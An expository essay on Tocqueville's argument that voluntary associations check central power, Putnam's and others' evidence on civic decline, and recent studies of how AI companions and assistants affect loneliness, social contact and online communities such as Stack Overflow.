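# Tocqueville on voluntary associations, and the effects of AI on civil society

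## How voluntary associations check central power in Tocqueville's account

A voluntary association is a group that people choose to join to pursue a shared purpose, such as a club, church, union or residents' group. These groups make up much of civil society, the associations and institutions that lie between the individual or family and the state and are separate from business. The French writer and politician Alexis de Tocqueville (1805–1859) made the best-known argument that a free country depends on them. In *Democracy in America*, he held that equal but isolated citizens cannot resist a central power, and that associations give them the strength and habits to do so. Later researchers, above all the American political scientist Robert Putnam, tried to measure what Tocqueville had described.

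Tocqueville came from an old noble family in Normandy. His great-grandfather Malesherbes defended Louis XVI and was executed during the French Revolution, and his parents escaped execution only because Robespierre fell first. Tocqueville was a junior magistrate at Versailles when the revolution of July 1830 brought in a new king, to whom he swore loyalty with open distaste. Nolla (2010) recounts in *Tocqueville's Democracy in America* that Tocqueville and a fellow magistrate, Gustave de Beaumont, then proposed an official mission to study American prisons. The mission got them out of an awkward position at home, and Tocqueville hoped that a book might make his name. They sailed in 1831. The first part of *Democracy in America* (1835) deals mainly with American political institutions, and the second (1840) with the effects of equality on feelings, habits and daily life. The Online Library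 of Liberty's critical edition also prints passages that Tocqueville cut before publication, including one on when a government should help associations.

### Why equality leaves people weak

In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville often uses "democracy" to mean a kind of society more than a system of voting. Such a society has what he called equality of conditions, in which nobody inherits a fixed rank and families rise and fall. He thought the United States had gone furthest in this direction. The description fits white Americans at best, since about two million people were then enslaved there.

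Tocqueville began with the check on central power that was lost when equality replaced aristocracy. In an aristocracy, a great lord could act alone because his tenants and dependants had to help him. The king needed such lords to run their districts, and he could not dismiss them at will because they held their position by birth. The inequality that burdened peasants therefore also limited the king. Tocqueville did not want to restore this order. He thought that it sacrificed the prosperity of the many to the grandeur of a few, and that any attempt to found liberty on privilege would now fail. He wanted to know what could obstruct central power in the lords' place.

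Tocqueville feared that people left to themselves would not even look for a substitute, because equality also encourages what he called individualism. The word was new, and he distinguished it from egoism, the old vice of loving oneself above everything. An individualist in his sense may be a decent person who withdraws into a small circle of family and friends and leaves the wider society to itself. He does so calmly, because he has enough money and education to look after himself and mistakenly concludes that he owes others nothing and needs nothing from them.

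The mistake shows when something happens that he cannot handle alone. He has no lord to command or protect him, his neighbours are as weak and busy as he is, and only the state seems strong enough to help. Tocqueville gave several other reasons why people turn to the state. Work and ambition leave people in an equal society little time for common affairs. Those with some property to lose fear disorder and will give up rights for quiet. People also resent being governed by a neighbour, who is their equal, far more than by a sovereign who stands above everyone, and each believes that any power he grants the sovereign is taken from his neighbours. On this account, people hand over their common affairs piece by piece without anyone having to seize power, and a ruler who wants to last has every reason to keep them strangers to one another.

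Tocqueville did not think equality alone determined how far power would centralise. English colonists brought juries, a free press and the habit of taking part in public affairs to America, so liberty there was older than equality. In continental Europe, absolute kings had levelled social ranks first, and when the nobility fell the people had little practice in running anything. Tocqueville thought war, violent revolution and ignorance also sped up centralisation.

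### What associations do about it

Most simply, an association gets something done without the state. In the 1835 volume, Tocqueville described how neighbours respond to an obstruction on a public road. They meet, deliberate, and start clearing it before any of them thinks of calling on an existing authority. Americans founded hospitals, schools, inns and churches in the same way. He wrote that the government led new undertakings in France, a great lord led them in England, and an association led them in the United States. He counted commercial companies as associations, though later writers on civil society usually leave them out.

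Tocqueville saw that associations are hardest to form in the democratic societies that most need them. A few nobles can easily form a powerful league because each has great resources and they already know one another. Ordinary citizens start as strangers and must gather in large numbers to have any influence. He therefore wrote of an *art* of association, which people have to learn and can forget. He thought newspapers helped scattered people find each other.

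Members of an association learn through practice how to keep order among a large number of people and accept common decisions they would not have made themselves. Their sympathies also widen. Tocqueville believed that feelings and ideas grow only through the action of people on one another, and that equality, by separating people, leaves few natural occasions for this. Local self-government works in a similar way, although nobody joins a township by choice. A man who cannot see how national affairs concern him sees at once why a road planned past the end of his property does. He needs his neighbours' goodwill to get his way, so he helps them, at first out of calculation and later from habit.

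The most direct check on power is the association itself, because a government can crush a lone objector unnoticed but cannot so easily do this to a body with money, members and a public voice. Tocqueville called such bodies "aristocratic persons" because ordinary citizens, by combining, gain a lord's power to resist without his hereditary privilege. A scientific or literary society can play this part as well as a political one, since in defending its own rights against the government it defends limits that protect everyone. Tocqueville also worried that citizens tend to regard strong associations with fear and jealousy, as if their strength were an unfair privilege, and so fail to defend them when the state moves to supervise them.

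Associations can teach people to cooperate without leading them to resist central power. A country might be full of choirs and sports clubs whose members work well together, yet have no group willing to oppose the government on anything. Tocqueville's answer was that civil associations, which people form for the purposes of ordinary life, are connected to political associations, which they form to influence government.

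Tocqueville argued that civil and political associations make each other easier. People who have run small affairs together are readier to attempt large ones, but in his account the stronger influence goes from politics to civil life. A person can imagine managing his private business alone, but not winning an election or changing a law, so politics gives everyone the idea of combining. Joining a political association also carries very little risk, whereas a beginner who joins a company risks his savings. Political associations are thus "great free schools" in which people learn how associations work. A government therefore cannot ban political associations and keep civil ones healthy, because when some associations are illegal and the line is unclear, cautious people stay out of all of them. On this view, rulers who favour civil associations because they distract citizens from politics are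 discouraging the political activity that gives rise to them.

Tocqueville was still wary of political associations. His main example was a convention of more than two hundred opponents of the tariff, who met in Philadelphia in October 1831, debated for ten days like a legislature, and declared the tariff unconstitutional. He thought the meeting had probably helped prepare the open revolt against the trade laws the following year. He accepted this danger because he was more afraid of a majority that held every public office and faced no organised minority. He thought Americans could take the risk partly because so many of them could vote. An association there could not pretend to speak for a silent majority and had to try persuasion. European associations more often organised themselves like armies and gave the power of all their members to a few leaders. Their members got little practice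 in governing themselves, so by his own reasoning the number of associations in a country is a poor measure of their value.

### The temperance pledge and the spiral of dependence

Tocqueville's favourite illustration is a public promise by a hundred thousand Americans not to drink strong liquor. When he first heard of it, he found it funny and could not see why such sober people were not content to drink water at home. He later understood that drunkenness was spreading around them and they wanted to make sobriety respectable. A great lord could discourage luxury by dressing plainly, because people would copy someone of his standing. Acting together gave the hundred thousand Americans a similar influence, which none of them had alone. Had they lived in France, Tocqueville supposed, each would have written separately to the government, asking it to oversee the taverns of the whole kingdom.

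Even if both methods reduced drinking by the same amount, the French petitioners would still be strangers to one another, and officials would have a new power of inspection in every town. The Americans would have a large organisation and some experience of running it, which they could use for another purpose. Tocqueville's case rests on this difference. The comparison is thin evidence, because he imagined the French half and gave no figures for drinking. The contrast also did not hold for long, because American temperance campaigners went on to demand legal prohibition, which Maine adopted in 1851 and the whole country in 1920.

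Tocqueville rejected the argument, made by some of his contemporaries, that if citizens were growing weaker, the government should become more capable and do what they no longer could. He thought that the more a government takes the place of associations, the more people lose the idea of associating and the more they need the government to step in. This loop is the mechanism that matters most for his forecast, and nothing within it would bring it to a stop. He also doubted that officials could manage the many small projects that Americans carried out together, and he thought they would be even worse at spreading opinions, since people find it hard to tell a government's advice from its orders.

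Tocqueville still accepted some public help for associations. In a passage he cut from the 1840 volume, he noted that American governments supported some associations and sometimes did their work for them, more than the English did, and he granted that useful things would otherwise go undone. He thought the state must never spare citizens all the trouble of uniting, and should withdraw as they learn to manage on their own. Nolla, who edited the drafts, warns readers to treat such passages with caution because Tocqueville chose to drop them, but this one is consistent with what he published.

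### Soft despotism

If the loop continues long enough, it ends in what later readers call soft despotism, in which a mild, protective power manages people's affairs until they can no longer govern themselves. Tocqueville said that the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not suit it and that he could find no name for it. He contrasted it with the rule of the Roman emperors, who could take any man's property or life but left most people's daily affairs alone. The new kind of rule would be gentler but would extend into everyone's daily affairs.

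Tocqueville imagined a crowd of similar people, each absorbed in small pleasures and in his own family and friends. A guardian stands over them, provides for their security and needs, directs their work and settles their inheritances. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, this power would keep people children for good. It covers society with small, complicated rules that even energetic people cannot get through. He wrote that "it does not break wills, but it softens them, bends them and directs them."

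Elections do not prevent this. Citizens leave their dependence briefly to choose a master, then return to it, and console themselves that they picked their own guardian. Tocqueville granted that an elected guardian is much better than one who answers to nobody, the worst kind in his view. But he thought freedom in small matters more important than freedom in great ones, because small matters come up every day. People who decide nothing between elections lose the habit of deciding, and he did not believe they would then choose their rulers well.

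In 1956 Friedrich Hayek, an economist and critic of state planning, recommended the chapter as a forecast of what the welfare state does to people's minds. His recommendation introduces a reprint of the chapter, *The Despotism of Democratic Nations* (1956). The text only partly supports his reading. In the next chapter, Tocqueville wrote that a democratic people needs an active and powerful central government, and that the task is to stop it from abusing its strength. To prevent such abuse, he relied on elected local bodies, independent courts and a free press as well as associations. He would have worried less about a large state surrounded by strong independent bodies than about a smaller one whose citizens were isolated.

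### Which parts can be tested

Tocqueville travelled, interviewed people and compared three countries, but he argues much of *Democracy in America* by deduction. James Schleifer, its translator, calls the writing "very deductive, even syllogistic". Still, several steps in the argument are factual claims that evidence could count against.

- Equality isolates people. This one is slippery, because the most equal country he knew was also the one with the most associations. He meant a tendency that good institutions can overcome, so a test has to compare places with similar institutions and different degrees of equality.
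- Taking part in associations makes people more cooperative and more capable. A researcher would have to show that members change after joining, since cooperative people may simply be the ones who join.
- Restricting political associations weakens civil ones. Tocqueville inferred this from seeing the two flourish or fail together, but a repressive government may be suppressing both at once.
- When government takes over a task, people associate less, and then need government more. Each half needs its own evidence. Voluntary work might shrink in one field and move to another, and public money might keep associations alive.
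- Strong associations restrain rulers. Here the counterexamples to look for are countries rich in associations that gave way to a dictator, or whose associations helped him.

Tocqueville also made value judgements, which no survey could refute. He thought it degrading for adults to live under a guardian, however kind and competent. "The nature of the master is much less important to me than the obedience," he wrote. A person might accept all his causal claims and still prefer to be well looked after. But Tocqueville predicted that this arrangement would not last, because incapable citizens would choose bad governments and eventually either build freer institutions or submit to a single master.

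## Putnam's evidence of decline and the case against it

Robert Putnam collected figures on how many associations a place had and how well it was governed, first for Italy and then for the United States. Tocqueville had given no such figures. Putnam relied on the idea of social capital, which he defined in *Bowling Alone* (2000) as social networks and the norms of reciprocity and trustworthiness that arise from them.

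The norm Putnam valued most is generalised reciprocity, in which people help someone without expecting anything specific back because they trust that somebody will help them later. A volunteer fire department in Oregon advertised its fund-raising breakfast with the slogan "Come to our breakfast, we'll come to your fire", though everyone knew the firefighters would come anyway. People who meet often also learn who keeps promises, so cheating damages their reputation. Reciprocity and reputation help with collective action problems, in which all would gain if enough people contributed but each does better by leaving the work to others. People who join nothing also get some of the benefit. If neighbours keep an eye on one another's houses, a man who is always travelling is less likely to be burgled too.

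Putnam distinguished two forms of social capital. Bonding social capital ties together people who are alike, as in an ethnic fraternal lodge or a fashionable country club. It provides loyalty and support in hard times, but it can harden a group against outsiders. Bridging social capital connects people across social divisions, and Putnam's examples include the civil rights movement and ecumenical religious groups. It spreads information and gives people a wider sense of who "we" are. He did not think social capital was always good. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, relied on a network of friends to do what he could not have done alone.

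Putnam measures social capital, which is about how easily people cooperate, whereas Tocqueville valued associations largely because they could obstruct a central power. Most of Putnam's evidence therefore concerns how well government works, and much less of it concerns whether people could resist a government that abused its power.

### The Italian regions

After 1970 Italy set up regional governments that looked identical on paper in places with very different social traditions, which created something close to an experiment. Putnam, Robert Leonardi and Raffaella Nanetti studied these governments for nearly twenty years, according to *Robert Putnam, social capital and civic community*, and published the results in *Making Democracy Work* (1993). They scored each government on matters such as how promptly it passed a budget and how well its officials answered citizens' enquiries, then compared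 the scores with measures of civic life.

The governments differed greatly in effectiveness. In his essay *Bowling Alone*, Putnam (1995) reported that the successful regions had high voter turnout, many newspaper readers, and many choral societies and football clubs. Wealth could also explain the difference, since the civic regions of the north were richer. Putnam argued from history that the civic networks came first and helped make the north prosperous. This is hard to establish because there are so few regions, and other things could have set them apart over so many centuries.

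### The decline in the United States

In the same essay, Putnam argued that Americans had been withdrawing from the associations that Tocqueville admired. These are some of his main series.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a public meeting on town or school affairs in the past year | 22% (1973) | 13% (1993) |
| Union members as a share of non-farm workers | 32.5% (1953) | 15.8% (1992) |
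| Members of parent-teacher associations | over 12 million (1964) | about 7 million (mid-1990s) |
| Adults who volunteer regularly | 24% (1974) | 20% (1989) |
| Spend a social evening with a neighbour more than once a year | 72% (1974) | 61% (1993) |
| Say that most people can be trusted | 58% (1960) | 37% (1993) |

The title "Bowling Alone" comes from a smaller data series on bowling. Between 1980 and 1993 the number of Americans who bowled rose by 10 per cent, while bowling in organised leagues fell by 40 per cent. "Alone" exaggerates, since people outside leagues mostly bowl with family or friends, but they gave up a regular evening with a wider group. This is roughly what Tocqueville meant by individualism, the withdrawal into a small circle of family and friends.

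Some of the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, the average number of memberships per person fell by about a quarter between 1967 and 1993 at each level of education. The trend is much less clear when all education levels are combined, because educated people join more groups and many more Americans had been to college by the end of the period. Americans were therefore joining fewer groups than their education would predict, which is a milder finding than a collapse in membership. Time diaries are stronger evidence of decline. In a later article, Putnam reported that time spent on clubs and organisations had fallen by roughly half since 1965, and informal socialising by perhaps a quarter.

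The 2000 book made fuller use of surveys by the Roper polling organisation, the source of the essay's figures on public meetings. Roper had regularly asked Americans about a dozen civic activities, from signing a petition to running for office. The share who had done none of them rose from 46 to 64 per cent in twenty years. In his review *The Public Vanishes*, the Princeton sociologist Starr (2000) disagreed with much of the book but thought these figures made it hard to deny that civic engagement had declined.

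Everett Carl Ladd, an analyst of public opinion, argued against Putnam in 1999 that new organisations had replaced the old ones and that giving and volunteering were rising. Putnam replied that giving had fallen as a share of income. He said volunteering had grown among people over sixty and people in their twenties, but polls showed no such growth in work on community projects. Starr accepted these replies. He was less convinced that social capital as a whole had fallen, because there is no common unit for comparing the loss of a regular card game with a friendship kept up by telephone.

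More recent figures mostly continue the decline. By 2024 about one American worker in ten belonged to a union. Gallup's polls show membership of a church, synagogue or mosque falling from 70 per cent of adults in 1999 to 47 per cent in 2020. Nearly two-thirds of households gave to charity in 2008 and fewer than half in 2018, according to Vital City's *Alexis de Tocqueville and the Art of Association*, an essay on American nonprofits. Total giving still rose, because foundations and wealthy donors gave more. Volunteering, by contrast, seems to have dipped and partly recovered. In government surveys, the share of Americans who volunteered through an organisation was 30 per cent in 2019, 23 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic, and 28 per cent in 2023.

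### What Putnam blamed

Putnam considered several possible causes of the decline and partly ruled some out. Americans were not moving house more often than in the 1950s, so mobility could not explain much. Women's paid work had probably hurt parent-teacher associations and women's clubs, but men's groups had shrunk as well. In the book he assigned about half of the decline to generational change, a quarter to television, and about a tenth each to suburban sprawl and pressures of time and money.

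Putnam used "generational change" to mean that less civic generations were replacing Americans born between about 1910 and 1940, who had voted more, joined more associations and trusted other people more all their lives. The older group made up two-thirds of the electorate in 1960 and one-third by 1992.

Starr objected that these shares combine two different declines. By Putnam's own analysis, the fall in voting, membership and trust was almost entirely generational, while people of all ages were playing cards and entertaining at home less. Generational change also explains little without a reason why the generations differ. Putnam suspected that growing up with television was a large part of the reason. Starr thought it at least as likely that the Depression and the Second World War had made public life seem urgent to one generation, and that later politics had made it seem remote and tainted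 to the next.

### Television in Java and broadband in Britain

Surveys that link television to low participation cannot show that television causes it, because people with little social life may watch more. To show cause, a researcher needs people who got more television for reasons unrelated to how sociable they were. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, used the mountains of Java, which block broadcast signals to some villages but not to others nearby.

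Olken surveyed more than 600 villages in 2003 and 2004. The villages had many associations, about one for every fifteen adults. Each extra channel that a village could receive was associated with another 14 minutes a day of television and radio, about 7 per cent fewer groups, and 11 per cent lower attendance per adult at group meetings. The share of people who said that most others could be trusted was also 4 percentage points lower. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and shared work on village facilities were affected most, while religious groups barely changed. People did not make up for it by visiting one another more.

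Olken checked the result against the spread of private television across Indonesia after 1993, when viewers outside the capital went from one state channel to as many as eleven. Each added channel cut the chance that a person took part in any social organisation by 2.4 percentage points. Radio and television signals tend to be strong in the same places, so he could not say how much of the effect in Java came from radio and how much from television.

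His most awkward finding for Putnam is that lower attendance at public meetings did not weaken the check on officials, at least for a small project that already had formal rules for supervision. Every village in the Java survey was building a road with public money, and officials had to account for the spending at open meetings. Where television reception was better, fewer people came, but just as many spoke, and they were just as likely to discuss corruption. Engineers worked out what each road had really cost and found no more theft in these villages. The result may not hold against a ruler who wanted to abolish the meetings.

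In Britain, broadband slows sharply as the copper wire between a house and its local telephone exchange gets longer. Engineers laid out the telephone network in the 1930s, when the length of that wire made no difference to a call. Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and social capital*, followed households from 1997 to 2017 and compared those near an exchange with those farther away, before and after broadband took off in 2005.

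After 2005, living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange lowered the likelihood of taking part in any organisation by 4.7 per cent. About 28 per cent of people took part in one, so the fall was a little over one percentage point. It was 7.8 per cent for environmental, voluntary and scout organisations taken together, and 5.1 per cent for political parties, trade unions and professional bodies. Distance had made no difference to these trends before broadband arrived, which strengthens the case that broadband caused the fall. People saw their friends as much as before. Fast internet therefore seems to have weakened only the wider associations, much as Tocqueville would have feared.

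An earlier study of eastern Germany found no significant effect of the internet on social capital. Geraci and colleagues point out that Germans took part in more associations to begin with and used the internet more for community affairs, while Britons used it more for shopping and entertainment. This explanation compares just two countries, so it is only suggestive. Still, the three studies together make it doubtful that a communication technology has a fixed effect on associations. They show that technology can reduce participation, but they cannot confirm that television caused a quarter of the decline in the United States.

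### Members, mailing lists and people kept out

Counting members can hide a change in what members do. The American Association of Retired Persons grew from 400,000 members in 1960 to 33 million in 1993. Politicians feared its lobbyists, but most of its members only paid dues and perhaps read a newsletter. Putnam called such groups "tertiary associations" and compared their members to fans of the same baseball team, who share a loyalty but do not know one another.

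Theda Skocpol, a political scientist and sociologist at Harvard, focused on this change in *Diminished Democracy* (2003). For much of American history, she argued, the important associations were volunteer-run national federations with local chapters and members from different social classes. From the 1960s, advocacy groups with professional staff in Washington replaced them. Putnam had mostly asked why ordinary people stopped joining associations. Skocpol also looked at the founders and leaders, who no longer needed a mass membership once they could raise money by mail. She feared a country of "managers and manipulated spectators" (quoted in Vital City).

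The two explanations are compatible, but Skocpol's matters more for checks on power. A federation lets someone who runs a meeting in a small town influence a national campaign. A bowling league also gives its members practice in running things, but no influence on national campaigns. A lobbying group has that influence, but its members get almost no practice. Tocqueville assumed that the same association would usually provide both practice and influence.

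The older associations also shut many people out. The Elks, a fraternal order whose decline Putnam counts as a loss, barred Black men until 1973. The Jaycees, a civic club for young businessmen, admitted women as full members only after losing in the Supreme Court in 1984. Putnam acknowledged that the 1950s and 1960s were no golden age for people marginalised for their race, gender, class or sexual orientation. He also thought the decline in intolerance might be connected with the decline of the old clubs. But associations that did not keep people out shrank too. In Roanoke, Virginia, membership of the local branch of the NAACP, the main Black civil rights organisation, fell from about 2,500 to a few hundred during the 1990s.

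### Clubs and the rise of the Nazi party

Germany in the 1920s is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that associations protect democracy. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) used old city directories to count 22,127 associations in 229 towns. Almost half were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' societies. The study matched the associations with a sample of Nazi party membership cards from 1925 to January 1933, when Hitler became chancellor.

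People joined the party at a 27 per cent higher rate in towns with an above-median number of associations per head. With town size and the shares of Catholics and manual workers held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in association density was associated with at least 15 per cent faster entry. Bridging clubs, such as chess clubs open to anyone who liked chess, also predicted entry, though perhaps less strongly than exclusive ones.

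Nazi party members used the clubs to recruit. Emil Wissner, a Marburg salesman who had belonged to gymnastics clubs since 1904, joined the party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to win over many others. New party members in Marburg belonged to more associations on average than people who did not join the party. This contradicts an old theory, close to Tocqueville's fears, that dictators draw their support from isolated people.

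Nationalism might have given some towns both more clubs and more Nazis. To test this, Satyanath and colleagues looked at gymnasts and singers in the 1860s, whose nationalism was mostly liberal. Towns where these groups had been strong still had more clubs in the 1920s, and more people there joined the Nazi party. The test assumes that the earlier clubs affected Nazi recruitment only through the later ones, which nobody can prove. The sociologist Dylan Riley had earlier argued, from evidence on twenty Italian regions, that associations helped fascism to grow. But another scholar's study of Italian elections found that civil society had sometimes held fascism back.

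The effect in Germany varied with political stability. Outside Prussia, the link between clubs and joining the Nazi Party was strong in federal states with unstable governments and absent in those with stable ones. In Prussia, the largest state, the link was small and could have been due to chance. A democratic coalition governed Prussia for most of the period. Parliament could remove a government only by forming a new one, and the interior ministry banned uniforms in public and for long periods kept Hitler from speaking. The states differed in other ways too, so stability may not be the whole explanation. Stability also did not protect Prussia's government, which the national chancellor removed by decree in July 1932.

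One bank clerk called the Wandervogel, a youth movement devoted to hiking and music, his "personal preparatory school for National Socialism." The Nazis banned it after they took power. An association can help a political movement grow even if that movement will not tolerate it once in government.

### When associations support democracy

Tocqueville's claim holds in a narrower form. Associations make it easier for people to act together, but what they then do depends on their aims and on the institutions around them. This is somewhat circular, because associations are supposed to restrain the state, yet in Germany they were safest for democracy where a state government was strong enough to restrain a violent party. Courts and elected governments have to provide part of the protection for democracy that Tocqueville's readers sometimes expect from associations.

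Associations also need some independence from the power they are meant to check. Vital City reports that in 2022, 68 per cent of American nonprofits received government grants or contracts, and government supplied 29 per cent of the sector's revenue. The United States has about 1.5 million registered charities, so public money has not crowded out associations in the simple way Tocqueville predicted. But paid staff now do most of the work in the larger charities, and a group that depends on government contracts has a reason to avoid offending the government. The funding figures do not show how often this keeps such groups quiet.

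A shared purpose may matter as much to civic life as membership does. Starr doubted that more picnics and bowling leagues would do much for politics, because people enter public life to get particular things done, and these are often divisive. Tocqueville also thought that people learn to combine more through politics than through private life. If they were right, residents who want a livelier civic life should start with a decision that matters to them, such as whether to close a school, because that will bring people to meetings.

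## What happens when AI replaces other people's company and help

Tocqueville expected the state to become the guardian of citizens who no longer helped one another. Brendan McCord argues in *Greatness and the Machine* (2026) that AI could take that role. His essay comes from the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains people who build AI tools. In soft despotism, as he reads Tocqueville, a protective power takes over people's affairs one task at a time. A general-purpose AI assistant could do the same much faster and in private.

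McCord imagines a journalist called Elena, who starts by asking an AI assistant to summarise long documents and gradually comes to use it by default. It narrows what she sees, but she files stories faster and her editor is delighted. Her rivals consult the same assistant and get the same consensus view, so nobody writes the story that would have challenged that view. Tocqueville treated the state's management of people's affairs and the pressure of majority opinion on their thoughts as separate dangers. McCord thinks a single AI assistant could combine them.

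McCord doubts that regulating AI companies or dividing their power would cure this kind of dependence, because it has no single centre to break up. His remedy is for designers to build AI tools that make their users more capable, much as a good teacher sets questions so that students will one day set their own.

Elena is fictional, so her story illustrates how dependence might grow but isn't evidence that it does. Tocqueville also wanted people to become capable together, and the remedy achieves only part of that. A man who learns to mend his own roof from an AI tutor becomes more capable, but he has one less reason to know his neighbours.

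Sabrina Schaeffer is much less worried. In *AI Can't Linger Over Dinner* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, she argues that Americans kept forming associations through wars, mass immigration and industrial revolutions, and will do so again. She describes a running club in a New England town that raises money for local causes, and Jewish parents at a Washington school who began meeting in one another's homes after the attacks of 7 October 2023. Residents of Capitol Hill formed the Itty Bitty Mosquito Population Committee because mosquitoes fly between gardens and no household can get rid of them alone.

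These examples show that people still start groups, but Putnam's claim was that fewer people take part overall, which can be true even if a few clubs are lively. The mosquito committee is more useful for judging the effects of AI, because an assistant can explain how to kill mosquitoes but cannot make the neighbours empty their flowerpots. AI is therefore more likely to replace the help that one person gives another than the work that needs many people at once. Schaeffer reports that some guests at a dinner she attended admitted they had been tempted to ask AI about car and home repairs instead of asking their families.

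### AI companions and time with other people

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. One worry is that time spent with it replaces time spent with people.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones.

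Random assignment makes this the best of the companion studies for isolating cause and effect, but the study could detect only a fairly large effect. A simple comparison of two groups of about 77 people will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Ten minutes a day is also a small dose, and the participants had not sought out a companion themselves.

Surveys can follow people who choose to use chatbots, and can do so for longer. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which the survey measured with a single question. Chatbot use did not predict a significant fall in social connection, which was a broader and steadier measure. But people who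 felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

Lonelier people may choose to use chatbots more, which is also a problem in surveys of television. This doubt applies especially to *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person. Someone one standard deviation above the average in intensity would be at about the 43rd percentile for time with people. The pattern was similar for users who confided more in chatbots or treated them more as companions.

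Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether heavy users' time with others had fallen or had always been lower. The study also lost 63 per cent of its original group, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. The heaviest users and the people with the highest well-being were less likely to return, while single people were more likely to. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for reasons for leaving that the first survey did not record, so the true link could be stronger or weaker than the one they found.

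The same paper makes an argument about social capital under the heading "From bowling alone to chatting alone". People usually use the telephone or social media to communicate with other people, but an AI companion does not put them in contact with anyone. If a man spends his evenings with a chatbot, his friends lose his company, even though they never chose to use one. Tocqueville described individualists who withdrew from society but kept their family and friends, so this displacement would go further. The survey did not include the users' friends, so it did not test whether they lose company in this way.

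### Two weeks without AI assistants

Most people use AI for tasks more than for company. Assistants might leave people more time for one another by speeding up their work, or they might remove the small requests for help that bring people into contact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tried to find out which by paying 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for fourteen days and others for only one.

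The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two groups. All participants had been using ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, and 84 per cent used it mostly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected ChatGPT messages that participants sent from other devices. The table compares the fourteen-day group with the one-day group. The last column shows where a person who began exactly in the middle would end up if scores follow a normal distribution.

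| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | New position of a person at the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | about the 46th |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | about the 57th |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | about the 54th |
| Daily working time | −0.05 (not significant) | no clear change |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | about the 43rd |

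The effect on loneliness is small. If a hundred people stood in order of loneliness, the average person would move about four places. The estimate is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect three times as large. In-person contact changed more. Time spent socialising was not significantly higher on average, but the gap between the groups widened over time. General mood and well-being did not change significantly.

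Giving up AI did not measurably lengthen participants' working day. This counts against the hope that AI assistants free up time to spend with other people, though participants reported only how long they worked, not how much they got done.

The follow-up reached 442 people, who by then could use AI again. Those who had stopped for fourteen days were still less lonely than the others. They said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but usage records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference. It is unclear why the effect lasted.

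Several features of the trial could have distorted the result. Participants knew how long they had to stop and rated their own loneliness. Those who managed fourteen days earned an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for one day. About 14 per cent of the fourteen-day group and 26 per cent of the one-day group left before the end. If the people who left the one-day group were those whose social lives were improving, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of giving up AI. But nearly a fifth of those who finished in the fourteen-day group had used AI at some point, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The trial is still much better evidence of cause than the companion surveys, because participants were assigned to the groups at random.

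Zhao and colleagues also asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed. About 42 per cent of the answers described an improvement, and about as many described little or no change. Only 7.7 per cent mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversation, but people might say the same after giving up television. The trial gives fairly good evidence that AI use reduces contact between people, but much weaker evidence that it does so by replacing the help they give each other.

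The result fits only part of Tocqueville's spiral, in which people who rely on a guardian lose the ability to manage without one. These participants went back to other people within days. Loneliness fell most among those who had held ChatGPT accounts longest, so they had apparently not lost the ability to reconnect. But most of them had formed their friendships and habits before ChatGPT existed, and a two-week trial cannot show what will happen to people who grow up with it.

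None of these studies of companions and assistants measured whether anyone joined, attended or helped to run an association. The closest measure was a question about belonging in one's community, which Guingrich and Graziano, and Zhang and colleagues, included in longer scales. A survey of 23,000 people by the Kettering Foundation and Gallup asked directly how often they went to community events and whether they had taken part in groups that try to improve local conditions. The civic scholar Peter Levine analyses it in *community engagement and concern for democratic values* (2026).

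Researchers cannot infer AI's effect on associations from loneliness or time with friends. When fast broadband reached British homes, people saw their friends as much as before but took part in fewer organisations. AI could likewise weaken associations without making anyone lonelier. It could also reduce casual contact without affecting associations.

### The questions programmers stopped asking

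Studies of online communities come closer to measuring shared work. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions and do much of the moderating without pay. A company owns it, so it is not a voluntary association in the full sense. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, report that users posted 108,563 new questions in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 25,566 in December 2024, a fall of about three-quarters.

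ChatGPT was not the only cause of the decline in activity on Stack Overflow. Volunteer moderators went on strike in 2023 over the company's policy on AI-generated answers, and users protested in 2024 when it agreed to share their work with OpenAI. These disputes show that people who had met only to exchange programming advice could organise against the company that owned the site. To estimate ChatGPT's own effect, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. They found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release (cited in Koren, Békés and colleagues, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, 2026).

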